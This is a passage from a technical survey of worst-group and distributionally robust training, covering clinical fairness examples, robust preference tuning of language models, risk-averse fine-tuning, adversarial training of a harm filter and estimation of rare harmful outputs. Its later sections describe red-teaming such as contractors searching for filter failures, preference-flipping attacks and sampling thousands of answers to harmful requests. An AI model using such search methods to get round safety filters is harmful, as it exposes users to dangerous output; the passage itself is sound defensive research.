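In one example, a model trained in California misclassified ill women and ill men as healthy at almost the same rate there. In Boston, that rate was 3.9 points higher for women and 0.8 points higher for men, which opened a gap of 3.2 points. Training that equalizes the groups in California controls only the gap there, while the gap in Boston also depends on how much each group's rate changes between the two places.

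Yang and colleagues also compared ways of choosing a model using the original hospital's data. Models chosen for having the smallest gap between patient groups there had larger gaps at new hospitals than models chosen because their internal features revealed the least about patients' demographics. The training method with the smallest average gap at new hospitals removes demographic information from those features, which group DRO does not do. But a small gap does not guarantee good care, because the gap can also shrink when a model makes more errors in the group that had fewer.

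### Levelling down

Suppose one group makes up 90 percent of patients and another the remaining 10 percent. Model E has error rates of 5 percent in the large group and 20 percent in the small one, or 6.5 percent on average. Model F has an error rate of 18 percent in both. Worst-group training would select model F, because its highest group error rate is 18 percent rather than 20. Compared with model E, model F lowers the small group's error rate by 2 percentage points and raises the large group's by 13.

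Among 1,000 patients, model F makes 2 fewer errors in the small group and 117 more in the large one. Model F has the lower average error rate only if the small group grows from 10 percent of patients to more than 87 percent, so a change in the patient mix would rarely justify using it.

Strictly, levelling down means making better-off people worse off without helping anyone. Model F doesn't meet this definition because it helps the small group slightly, but a third model with an error rate of 20 percent in both groups would. A rule that minimizes the gap between groups would choose this third model over model E, whereas worst-group training would rank the two equally. Pfohl and colleagues study worst-case objectives partly because constraints that equalize performance often make a model worse for every group, including the one it already served badly.

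Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that many fairness methods level down in this way and that researchers seldom measure or justify the harm. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) report in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* that existing fairness methods for image classifiers reduced accuracy in all groups, and most in the groups that had been doing best. The criticism of leveling down applies most directly to rules that require equality, but it also applies to group DRO when the worst group's gain on the training data disappears in testing and the other groups' losses remain.

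There are also reasons to prioritize the worst-off group. Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert (2026), in *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization*, equate maximizing worst-group accuracy with the philosopher John Rawls's max-min criterion. This criterion rests on the idea that people who did not know which position they would occupy would want the worst position to be as good as possible. A badly served group may also have received poor care in the past, which would make further errors more harmful. Where users can leave a service, high losses can also drive the group away.

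These reasons support giving extra weight to the small group, but max-min gives no weight to the large group's losses as long as the large group remains better off than the small one. Rawls wrote in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974) that he did not intend the criterion for small-scale questions such as how a doctor should treat patients. A developer who gives extra weight to errors in the small group could still reject model F, and would choose it only if one such error counted at least 58.5 times as much as an error in the large group.

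### Limiting the cost to other groups

One repair is to cap the harm to each group relative to ordinary training:

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_h(\theta) \le L_h(\hat\theta_{\text{ordinary}}) + \delta_h \;\text{ for every group } h.$$

If we apply this rule to error rates instead of losses and set the cap at 1 point, it excludes model F but would allow a model with error rates of 6 and 19 percent. To set the cap $\delta_h$, the developer must state openly how much one group may lose for another's benefit. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell instead propose minimum standards that every group must reach, which direct effort toward improving results for groups that fall below them.

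If the hospital knows each patient's group, it can also use a different model for each group. Using model E for the large group and model F for the small one gives error rates of 5 and 18 percent, so the small group gains and nobody loses. *A Roadmap for Boosting Model Generalizability for Predicting Hospital Encounters for Asthma* proposes a two-model system of this general type. Clinicians name the groups that matter to them, and developers find which of these the model performs poorly on. To improve performance in those groups while maintaining it in the others, developers add extra copies of those groups' records to the training data, with the most copies for the smallest groups.

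Some evidence favors tailored models. *Development and Validation of a Personalized Model With Transfer Learning* compared one model for all patients with models adapted to individual patients, using the same 20 predictors of acute kidney injury. Across 20 high-risk groups, the AUC was 0.61 for the single model and 0.65 for the adapted ones. In Pfohl and colleagues' tests, however, separate models rarely beat the shared one.

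Pfohl and colleagues recommend collecting more data on badly served groups, or measuring features that make their outcomes easier to predict. Either could lower the small group's error rate without raising the large group's.

### Groups that are unnamed or too small

Even a developer who accepts much worse performance for other groups may fail to protect underrepresented people. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) points out that the people a model serves worst often differ from others in several ways at once, such as race, income and gender. Group DRO applied to sex and race separately could lower the error rate for women and for Black patients while raising it for Black women. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that dividing patients by one attribute at a time could hide such failures.

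Treating every combination of patient attributes as its own group soon produces tiny groups. Pfohl and colleagues used six age bands, two sexes and five categories of race and ethnicity, which would make 60 groups if combined. If these attributes were independent, the 212,140 Stanford patients would include about 540 Black women aged 18 to 30. At the average death rate for that age band, about four of them would have died in hospital. With a quarter of the records set aside for testing, a developer would have to judge the model's predictions for this group from about one death.

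Estimates from small samples are unreliable even for common outcomes. If a model is wrong about 10 of 50 patients, the 95 percent confidence interval for its error rate runs from roughly 10 to 33 percent. With many such groups, one may look worst only by chance, and worst-group training will then concentrate on noise. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, repeatedly drew samples of 1,000 people from standard datasets and found that measures of fairness between groups varied widely from one sample to the next, even when they kept the model fixed and changed only the test sample.

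Privacy protection makes it even harder to learn from small groups. Differential privacy limits how much a trained model can reveal about any one person. The standard algorithm does this by capping the size of each person's gradient and adding random noise to every update. The cap can undo the extra influence that worst-group training is meant to give people in badly served groups.

Sampling a small group more often does not remove the limit. Using a person's record more often reveals more about it, so the cap must be lower. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues show that in long training runs, the lower cap cancels out the gain from more frequent sampling, so the most a group can contribute to an update is proportional to its number of members, however often the algorithm samples it. The updates from larger groups can overwhelm those from a very small one.

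Their own algorithm fills each batch according to the group weights and sets a separate cap for each group. On CelebA, where the task this time was to predict gender, worst-group accuracy rose from 16.7 percent with standard private training to 64.4 percent, and average accuracy across the groups rose from 67.8 to 75.9 percent. On bank-fraud data, worst-group accuracy rose from 0.9 to 46.3 percent. The researchers did not run into the limit on small groups in these tests, but the smallest group in their digit dataset had 474 examples, far more than many combinations of patient attributes would have. Their privacy guarantee covers a person's features and outcome but not the person's group, which could itself be sensitive.

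### When fixing one cue strengthens another

Even if a developer names a large enough group, correcting for only one of several spurious cues may still harm people. Li, Evtimov and colleagues found in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2022) that making a model rely less on one cue can make it rely more on another. Yang and colleagues cite this result when discussing a limitation of *Change is Hard*, which considered only one attribute at a time.

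Suppose an X-ray classifier can use three signals (the numbers here are invented). Visible signs of disease indicate the right diagnosis for 80 percent of patients. The scanner type and a marker on the image each indicate it for 90 percent of patients in training, but only because of how the hospital happened to collect its data. If the two diagnoses are equally common and the signals' errors are independent, the best classifier adds up the signals, weighting each by its log odds of being right. The weights are about 1.4 for the signs of disease and 2.2 for each spurious signal.

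When a patient's marker is misleading but the scanner points to the correct diagnosis, the two cancel out and the prediction depends on the signs of disease. The classifier is therefore right about 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 percent of patients with misleading markers. If the developer balances the data so that the scanner no longer predicts the diagnosis, the scanner's weight falls to zero. The marker's weight of 2.2 then always outweighs the 1.4 for the signs of disease, and the classifier is wrong about all of these patients.

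The developer's test would look like a success, because accuracy would now be the same with either scanner. Grouping patients by diagnosis, scanner and marker would expose the problem, but it would create eight groups instead of four. If the scanner and marker are misleading independently of each other, both would be misleading for only 1 percent of patients with each diagnosis.

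## Language models trained for the worst topic, task or group of raters

A language model's inputs don't divide into obvious groups the way hospital patients divide by age and sex. Developers have grouped training data by source of text, kind of prompt, level of difficulty and population of raters. The choice determines which changes in deployment worst-case training prepares the model for. For example, grouping by source of text prepares it for users who bring it mostly legal documents, while grouping by rater prepares it for users whose tastes differ from the majority's.

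The earliest work dealt with pretraining text. In *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (2019), Oren and colleagues used topics as groups so that a model would do well on whichever topics its users raised. A plain worst-group objective works poorly for text because some kinds of text are hard to predict however good the model is. *DoReMi* (2023) therefore compares a small model's loss on each source of text with a reference model's loss, and gives more weight to sources where the small model has the most room to improve. The resulting weights set the data mixture for ordinary training of a larger model.

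### Preference tuning for the worst-served country

In preference tuning, people compare two answers to the same prompt, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they preferred. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used version, trains on these comparisons without a separate reward model to predict people's ratings.

Let $y_w$ be the preferred answer to prompt $x$, $y_l$ the rejected one, $\pi$ the model and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model before tuning. DPO computes a margin

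$$m = \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right),$$

which measures how far training has shifted the model toward the preferred answer. The loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. Ordinary DPO averages it over all comparisons, so a large group of raters can outvote a small one. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, minimize the loss of the worst group instead:

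$$\min_\pi \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{P_g}\big[\log(1+e^{-m})\big].$$

As in group DRO for images, the ambiguity set contains every mixture of the groups.

They tested the idea on Gemma-2B, a small Google model, using questions from an international opinion survey. The groups were Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 questions each. In each prompt, they named a country and asked for its people's opinion. They treated the most popular answer in that country as preferred and a random alternative as rejected. In this experiment, they replaced the DPO loss with a squared loss with a fixed target margin.

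The paper's charts, averaged over five runs, show that worst-group training lowered the loss and raised the accuracy for the worst-served country, and narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served countries. The two countries that received extra weight already had poor results before preference tuning. If the paper numbers the countries in the order it lists them, these were Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most data of the five, so a shortage of examples would not explain its poor results.

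The test set was a tenth of the same survey data, or about 31 to 71 questions per country, so the results only cover a change in which countries the users come from. The method also doesn't help people who disagree with most others in their country, because it counts the majority's answer in each country as correct.

Ramesh and colleagues also ran simulations with two groups and 300 comparisons. When the groups differed only in size, weighting each comparison in inverse proportion to its group's size worked nearly as well as worst-group training. When one group was harder to learn, worst-group training usually did better. This resembles the image results, where balanced data achieved most of the gain except on MultiNLI. But in some simulations, the squared-loss version overfitted and chose worse answers than its ordinary counterpart. Ramesh and colleagues say their method offers no significant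 advantage when groups are balanced and similarly difficult, and that it may lower average performance.

### One model for raters who disagree

Naming the country in the prompt lets the model give different answers to different groups, but a chatbot often has no information about which group a user belongs to. Suppose that 80 percent of users want answer X and 20 percent want answer Y. Each group rates its favorite 1 and the other group's favorite 0, and both rate a compromise, Z, at 0.6. A model with information about each user's group could give everyone their favorite answer. Without that information, always giving X maximizes the average rating, at 0.8. Worst-group training favors Z, which raises the minority's rating from 0 to 0.6 and lowers the majority's from 1 to 0.6.

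Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues address this problem in *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024). Their paper includes an impossibility result for aligning a model with diverse preferences through a single reward model. They fit several reward models, alternating between guessing which raters share preferences and fitting a model to each guessed group. The language model then maximizes the lowest of the expected rewards:

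$$\max_\pi \min_k \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_k(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The second term penalizes the model for moving far from where it started. *MPO* (2025) shows that this is equivalent to training on a weighted sum of the rewards when an adversary chooses the weights.

This method compares reward levels across groups, but comparisons between answers don't determine those levels. Adding 5 to every score from one group's reward model leaves its predicted preferences unchanged but makes that group look better off. The developer must therefore put the rewards on a common scale, and the choice of scale can decide which group counts as worst. Ramesh and colleagues' method avoids this problem because the DPO loss depends only on differences between answers' scores.

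*Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studies models that let users state the balance they want between helpfulness and length. When a user asks for an unusual balance, the method generates answers for several similar balances and keeps the one that scores best on the balance requested. It won up to 69 percent of comparisons against a baseline that generated the same number of answers for the exact balance requested. The method doesn't retrain the model, so it doesn't make answers worse for other users, but it needs a reward model that scores unusual preferences correctly.

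### Balls around the preference data

If nobody knows the raters' groups, a developer can train for the worst distribution in a ball around the whole set of comparisons. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues did this in 2025 with Wasserstein and KL balls. The Wasserstein version adds a penalty when small changes to a comparison would change its loss a lot. The KL version gives each comparison a weight that grows exponentially with its loss, as KL balls generally do. In their tests, they changed how much each of several qualities counted toward a good answer.

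Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, a paper first posted in September 2025, repeat these tests with a different training method. The current model writes two answers, $a^1$ and $a^2$, to each prompt, and a reward function $r$ scores both. Training then fits the change in the answers' relative probability to the difference in their scores, using the loss

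$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi(a^1 \mid x)}{\pi_t(a^1 \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(a^2 \mid x)}{\pi_t(a^2 \mid x)}\right] - \big[r(x,a^1)-r(x,a^2)\big]\right)^2,$$

where $\pi_t$ is the model that wrote the answers and $\eta$ controls the size of the update. The robust versions minimize the worst-case value of this loss over a Wasserstein, KL or chi-square ball.

Sahu and Wells first trained GPT-2 to write text with a reward weighted 90 percent toward fear and 10 percent toward anger, then scored its output under every other mix of the two. The ordinary methods did well near the training mix and steadily worse further from it. The robust versions kept more of their reward, and the chi-square version was the most stable. In a second test, they trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on pairs of qualities, such as honesty and safety, and scored it on five measures, including three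 not used in training. The robust versions did better on those three.

The ambiguity sets may not explain the first result. If a given answer always receives the same score, reweighting the training answers cannot turn a reward for fear into a reward for anger, so the chi-square and KL balls would exclude that shift. Perhaps the robust models did better because they specialized less in the training reward.

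In the third test, Sahu and Wells trained Llama models on prompts from one dataset, with preferences from an automatic reward model, and tested them on human comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness from another dataset. This shift was not designed to match a ball around the training distribution. The table gives the percentage of test pairs in which training moved the model toward the answer people had preferred.

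| Training method | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Llama, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.1 | 72.9 |
| DPO, Wasserstein ball | 73.5 | 74.2 |
| DPO, KL ball | 74.1 | 75.4 |
| Relative reward | 73.8 | 75.0 |
| Relative reward, Wasserstein ball | 76.1 | 76.9 |
| Relative reward, KL ball | 76.4 | 77.3 |
| Relative reward, chi-square ball | 77.3 | 78.0 |

The balls raised DPO's scores by 1.3 to 2.5 points and the relative-reward method's by 1.9 to 3.5 points. The reported uncertainty for each score is 1.1 to 1.6 points, so the smaller gains could be due to chance, although every robust version beat its ordinary counterpart. The measure is also limited because a model can shift toward the better answer and still be more likely to give the worse one.

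Sahu and Wells also prove that robust training need not require much more data than ordinary training. For a linear reward and a simple type of model with $d$ parameters, the squared error in the parameters shrinks roughly as $d/n$ with $n$ comparisons, as it does in ordinary training. Earlier proofs for robust DPO gave only the slower rate $\sqrt{d/n}$. This error is measured from the best model for the chosen ball, so the result doesn't show whether the ball contains the deployment distribution. The proof covers Wasserstein and KL balls, and Sahu and Wells conjecture that it extends to chi-square balls, which did best in their tests.

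### A set with three levels

A single ball treats every kind of change alike. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) instead sets separate limits on changes to the sizes of the groups, the prompts within each group, and the preferences between two given answers. The prompts can move a limited distance in the model's internal representation, much as features can in Jo and colleagues' hierarchical set. The adversary can also reverse each recorded preference with probability at most $\rho$.

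The limit on reversals has a simple effect. Reversing a preference changes the margin from $m$ to $-m$, which raises the DPO loss by exactly $m$, since

$$\log(1+e^{m}) - \log(1+e^{-m}) = m.$$

The adversary therefore reverses preferences only when the margin is positive, and the worst-case loss is

$$\log(1+e^{-m}) + \rho\,\max(m,0).$$

In ordinary DPO, a larger margin always lowers the loss. With this penalty, the best margin is $\log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$ when $\rho$ is below one half, which is about 4.6 for $\rho = 0.01$ and 1.4 for $\rho = 0.2$. When $\rho$ is one half or more, the best margin is zero, so the model learns nothing from the comparison.

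Jian and Yang built their tests to match the three levels. Small models completed the openings of social-media posts, and an automatic scorer preferred completions that expressed mostly fear. The researchers sorted the data into six clusters, which made up 40, 25, 15, 10, 7 and 3 percent of the training set. They then made the clusters equally common, replaced words in the prompts with synonyms, changed the preferred emotion to mostly anger, or did all three. The table gives worst-group accuracy, in percent, for the Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters.

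| Training | No shift | Cluster sizes | Prompt wording | Preferred emotion | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 77.8 | 76.2 | 77.0 | 78.2 | 76.4 |
| DPO, Wasserstein ball | 84.1 | 78.9 | 82.2 | 81.5 | 78.8 |
| Group level only | 77.3 | 76.8 | 78.3 | 79.2 | 76.1 |
| Prompt level only | 83.8 | 80.4 | 81.1 | 83.0 | 79.7 |
| Preference level only | 78.3 | 78.0 | 79.8 | 80.0 | 76.1 |
| All three levels | 85.1 | 81.7 | 82.6 | 82.3 | 79.9 |

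The full method beat DPO by 3.5 to 5.6 points under the four shifts, but by 7.3 points with no shift. The gains from the separate levels also don't match the shifts each level was designed for. When cluster sizes changed, the group level added only 0.6 points, less than the variation between runs, while the prompt level added 4.3. The prompt level also did best when the preferred emotion changed. These results suggest that the method works largely by regularizing the model, which can help with or without a shift.

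The group level may have failed because its set was too small. Making the six clusters equally common moves about 32 percent of the probability from the larger clusters to the smaller ones, but the largest limit Jian and Yang tried was 20 percent. They also chose the limits by average accuracy on validation data with no shift, which gave them little reason to pick a large set.

Averaged over the four shifts, the full method raised worst-group accuracy by 4.7 points for this Qwen model and 3.3 points for one with 3 billion parameters. For Llama models, the gain was 4.7 points with 3 billion parameters but only 0.5 with 1 billion. On the smaller Llama model, the Wasserstein ball did worse than plain DPO when cluster sizes changed, with 80.9 percent against 83.4 percent.

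### Difficulty groups that change during training

Language models often learn to solve math problems through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each problem several times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) groups the problems by how often the model has recently solved them. Problems move between groups as the model improves, so the ambiguity set changes during training.

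Their first method gives more weight to groups with a higher average loss. In an idealized form, if $L_b$ is the loss of group $b$ and there are $B$ groups, it minimizes

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\log\sum_{b=1}^{B} e^{\eta L_b},$$

where $\eta$ controls how strongly the weights favor the worst group. This value is never below the worst group's loss and exceeds it by at most $\log(B)/\eta$. The second method keeps the average number of attempts per problem at four but gives more attempts to groups whose training signal is noisier. In theory, the best number of attempts is proportional to the square root of the noise variance. If half the problems have four times the variance of the other half, they should get about 5.3 attempts each and the others 2.7.

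In this setting, a group can have a high loss without having a high error rate. The standard algorithm scores each attempt relative to the other attempts at the same problem, so the scores for a problem average zero whether the model usually succeeds or usually fails. Under Panaganti and colleagues' definition, a group's loss at the time the model makes its attempts therefore mainly reflects how far the model has moved from its starting point. If every attempt at a problem fails, they all receive the same score, so giving the problem extra weight teaches the model nothing about solving it.

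They trained three Qwen models on about 14,100 math problems. The table shows the percentage of test problems that the best checkpoint of each run solved at least once in eight attempts.

| Parameters | Standard training | More weight on high-loss groups | More attempts on noisy groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
| 4 billion | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| 8 billion | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 |

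These are gains of 4.9 to 7.4 points. In a smaller experiment on the MATH benchmark, reweighting raised first-attempt accuracy in the worst group from 33.9 to 39.6 percent. Panaganti and colleagues did not deliberately create a deployment shift, but the test problems came from different sources than the training set, mostly math competitions and textbooks. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, differed most in subject from the training set, and reweighting raised accuracy on it by 1.6 to 5.3 points.

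Average accuracy improved along with worst-group accuracy, unlike in many of the image and hospital tests. This is probably because a model gains little from more training on problems it already solves, so it loses little when training shifts to harder ones. The method therefore makes training more efficient, whether or not deployment differs from training.

### Accuracy, helpfulness and safety

Most of these results concern accuracy or how well answers match people's tastes. The human comparisons in Sahu and Wells's third test come closest to measuring safety, but their score combines helpfulness with harmlessness, so a gain could come entirely from helpfulness. The largest model in the preference and reasoning tests had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading chatbot is likely to have.

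In one experiment, Jian and Yang simulated an attacker who reverses 10 to 40 percent of the preferences in the training data, and they defended against it using only the preference level of their method. A method designed for random errors did best when the attacker reversed preferences at random, but Jian and Yang's method did best when the attacker reversed the clearest preferences at the higher rates of attack. The penalty on large margins may explain their method's success, because it limits how confident the model can become about any one comparison. They measured accuracy on clean test preferences about emotional text, so the experiment does not show whether the method would keep a chatbot from learning to give dangerous answers.

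Ramesh and colleagues suggest, but did not test, using helpfulness and harmlessness as groups. This would apply worst-group training to safety more directly, and a model could no longer make up for poor performance on harmful requests by being more helpful elsewhere. As with groups of patients, though, one kind of prompt may have a higher loss simply because it is harder.

Grouping data by rater can make a model less safe. Worst-group training favors the least satisfied group, whatever that group wants. If a few raters prefer answers that help with violence, a model that refuses will have its highest loss on them, and training will push it toward their preferences. To prevent this, a developer would have to exclude such preferences first or enforce safety rules separately.

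A low average loss in every group also doesn't rule out tail risk, meaning rare but serious failures among the answers a model samples. A model could satisfy every group of raters and still give a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts.

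## Rare harmful outputs of language models

A chatbot that is safe on average can still give a dangerous answer in two ways. It may answer an unusual prompt badly every time (a tail of prompts), or it may answer an ordinary prompt badly on rare occasions because it picks its words partly at random (a tail of samples). A deployment shift can make bad prompts more common, but it doesn't change the chance of a bad answer to a given prompt as long as the developer leaves the model and its settings alone. Testers usually draw only one or a few answers for each prompt, so they miss the bad answers that a prompt rarely produces.

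### Worst-case answers, average prompts

Risk-averse preference tuning applies CVaR to a model's answers. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, write its objective as

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(G(x,Y)\big)\big], \qquad G(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

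Here $D$ is the distribution of training prompts, $Y$ is an answer sampled from the model $\pi$, and $G$ is the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Because higher rewards are better, CVaR is now the average of $G$ over the fraction $\alpha$ of answers where $G$ is lowest. By the equivalence derived earlier, an adversary can multiply the probability of any answer to a prompt by up to $1/\alpha$, but it cannot make any prompt more common. The objective therefore guards against the worst answers to each prompt but still averages over prompts.

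Suppose 99 percent of prompts are ordinary, 1 percent are of a rare type, and a judge scores the harm in each answer from 0 to 100. Model A's answers always score 1 on ordinary prompts and 50 on rare ones, while Model B's always score 2 and 10. Each model's answers to a given prompt are equally harmful, so CVaR for that prompt equals the average. Ignoring the penalty, the objective is 1.49 for A and 2.08 for B, so training picks A even though its answers to rare prompts are more harmful. If the adversary could instead choose the worst tenth of all prompt-answer pairs, the scores would be 5.9 for A and 2.8 for B, and training would pick B.

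A model flexible enough to give the best possible answer to every prompt would avoid this choice. A flexible model could do much the same with the conditional set that Sahoo and colleagues used for survey data. In practice, training time is limited, and rare types of prompts have little influence on training.

### Training on the lowest-scoring answers

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) introduced this kind of tuning. Its algorithm departs slightly from the formula. At each step, the model answers a batch of different prompts and trains only on the answers with the lowest returns in the whole batch. This gives more weight to hard prompts as well as to unlucky answers, but only up to a limit. At $\alpha = 0.2$, a type of prompt that makes up 1 in 10,000 of all prompts can account for at most 1 in 2,000 of the answers used for training.

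A model trained only on failures may never learn what a good answer looks like. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore start from a model already tuned on positive or non-toxic text, train on full batches at first, and then gradually reduce the selected share of each batch to $\alpha$.

The models had to complete film reviews positively and internet text without toxicity. The table gives the average score on the worst prompts in each test set, such as the openings of the most negative reviews. Higher scores are better.

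| Task and model | Standard tuning | Risk-averse tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, GPT-2 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Film reviews, GPT-J | −1.51 | −1.11 |
| Wikipedia comments, GPT-2 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| Toxic web text, GPT-2 | 2.56 | 2.83 |

The toxicity gains are several times larger than the variation between training runs. The film-review results are less certain, because the GPT-2 scores varied by 0.4 to 0.5 between runs and the GPT-J comparison used a single run. Average reward did not fall, and in the two tasks that Chaudhary and colleagues charted, the risk-averse model did better across the whole range of prompts. However, GPT-2 became less fluent. Its perplexity on positive reviews, a measure of how poorly a model predicts real text, rose from 44.3 to 47.4. Lowering $\alpha$ from 0.4 to 0.2 raised both the reward and the perplexity.

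These scores average over answers to bad prompts, so they measure the tail of the prompt distribution. They give little information about how often the model writes a very bad answer to a prompt it normally handles well.

Liu and colleagues follow the formula more closely. For each prompt they sample several answers, and a small network predicts the cutoff below which an answer belongs to the tail. They also make $\alpha$ an input to the model, so a developer can choose after training how cautious the model should be. Another small network turns $\alpha$ into weights on five sets of extra parameters, which add about 1 percent to the model's size.

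They trained this adjustable model at five values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.9 and tested it at values in between. For comparison, they trained separate models with Chaudhary and colleagues' method at fixed values. The table shows results for a model with 70 million parameters. Each score is the CVaR at the stated share, and higher is better.

| Training | Harmlessness, worst 20% | Harmlessness, worst 80% | Positive sentiment, worst 20% | Positive sentiment, worst 80% |
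|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at $\alpha = 0.1$ | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Fixed at $\alpha = 0.9$ | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Adjustable | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

Training for the worst tenth greatly improved harmlessness scores in the tail without lowering them nearer the average. It lowered the sentiment score at 80 percent from 0.89 to 0.79. That matches the usual trade-off, but the scores varied by about 0.25 between runs, so the difference could be due to chance. The harmlessness score also doesn't measure helpfulness, so a model that answered every question with a bland refusal might score well.

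Liu and colleagues point out that no accepted procedure exists for choosing $\alpha$, and that someone could misuse the control to make a model less cautious. For medical, legal and emergency uses, they recommend restricting users to a tested range of $\alpha$ values.

### Looking for bad answers during training

Preference tuning directly lowers the probability of a bad answer only when the model writes that answer. As the model improves, it writes fewer bad answers, so it gets fewer corrections. CVaR training has the same problem. At $\alpha = 0.01$, a method that keeps only the worst answers discards 99 percent of what it samples, and a one-in-a-million answer will probably not be among the samples at all.

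Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, train a second model to write low-reward answers more often. It aims at the distribution

$$\sigma(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi(y \mid x)\, e^{-r(x,y)/\lambda},$$

which has the same exponential weights as the worst case in a KL ball, with the negative reward as the loss. The main model learns from its own answers as usual, and an added term lowers the probability of the second model's answers. The second model keeps adapting as the main one improves, so the supply of bad examples doesn't dry up.

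In a small test, a model completed one sentence with at most two tokens (words or parts of words), so the researchers could calculate the exact total probability of swear words and similar terms. Standard training reduced this probability quickly and then stalled. The new method continued to reduce it, reaching a much lower level with almost the same average reward.

Zhao and colleagues then tuned models with 135 million and about 1 billion parameters on 20,000 prompts, some of them adversarial. They counted an answer as bad if its reward fell below a strict threshold. On new prompts, their method offered a better trade-off between average return and the frequency of bad answers. With the smaller model, this advantage appeared only among versions that gave few bad answers.

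The main drawback is the extra computation. Sampling from two models took about twice as long, so Zhao and colleagues gave their method half as many updates as the other methods. It still did better when training was nearly complete. When they weakened the penalty for moving away from the starting model, training took longer to settle, and their method did much worse than the others, which had received twice as many updates.

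### Training on inputs found by search

All these methods use only the prompts the developer has collected. Adversarial training adds inputs that people or programs find by searching for failures, so it can include inputs that reweighting the original data could never produce. Its ambiguity set is in effect whatever those searches find.

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) tested this on a deliberately simple task. A language model continued short pieces of fiction, and a second model, the filter, had to reject any continuation that injured a character. Contractors looked for injuries that the filter missed, and the researchers retrained the filter on what they found. After three rounds, these examples and automatic paraphrases of them made up about 11 percent of the training data.

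The contractors then needed about twice as long to find a new failure, with the average time rising from 13 to 26 minutes with a software aid and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. Ordinary performance did not change. On 100,033 randomly chosen snippets, which contained 2,447 injuries, the original and final filters each missed two. Human raters liked the filtered stories about as much as unfiltered ones. Both filters rejected about a quarter of harmless snippets, but this mattered little because the story generator could produce another. Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of the system's reliability to this strictness, so similar results may be harder to get in tasks where rejecting a good answer matters more.

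Training against one method of finding failures gave some protection against others. Filters trained only on the earlier rounds were already harder to fool with the method used in the last one. The failures that contractors found in the final filter were also somewhat milder, often implying an injury without describing it. But when the researchers attacked the models with different strategies, they found more blatant failures, including direct injuries. A patient attacker could also still fool a filter if doing so takes 44 minutes.

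More recent evidence on whether the protection carries over is encouraging but limited. Zhao and colleagues ran an automated adversarial search on ten new prompts and counted it as successful if any of 1,000 answers was bad. The search succeeded less often against models trained with their method than against the others, even though the method looks for bad answers rather than bad prompts. Ten prompts are too few to show how far the protection extends.

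### Why an average cannot certify a rare failure

If a model fails on average once in a million uses, the chance of at least one failure in a million uses is about 63 percent. A test on 10,000 prompts would have a 99 percent chance of finding no failures. To show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million, a developer would need about three million representative tests without a failure. Ziegler and colleagues' test could barely distinguish a filter that missed two injuries from one that missed three. Even two misses in 100,033 snippets is a rate of about 20 in a million.

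Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how much harmful behavior a test can miss when it samples only one answer per request. They gave five safety-tuned models 313 plainly worded harmful requests and sampled one answer to each, then 10,000 answers to each. The table shows the percentage of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

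| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

An automatic judge classified the answers as harmful or safe, and its errors also accumulate over 10,000 attempts. If it mislabeled one safe answer in 10,000 as harmful, it would flag at least one answer for 63 percent of requests, even if the model's answers were all safe. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain.

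Sampling 10,000 answers to every prompt is expensive. Angell and colleagues reduce the number with importance sampling, a standard method for estimating the probability of rare events. They sample from a variant of the model, $q$, that gives harmful answers more often, and then correct for the difference:

$$\hat p(x) \;=\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{q(y_i \mid x)}\, h(y_i),$$

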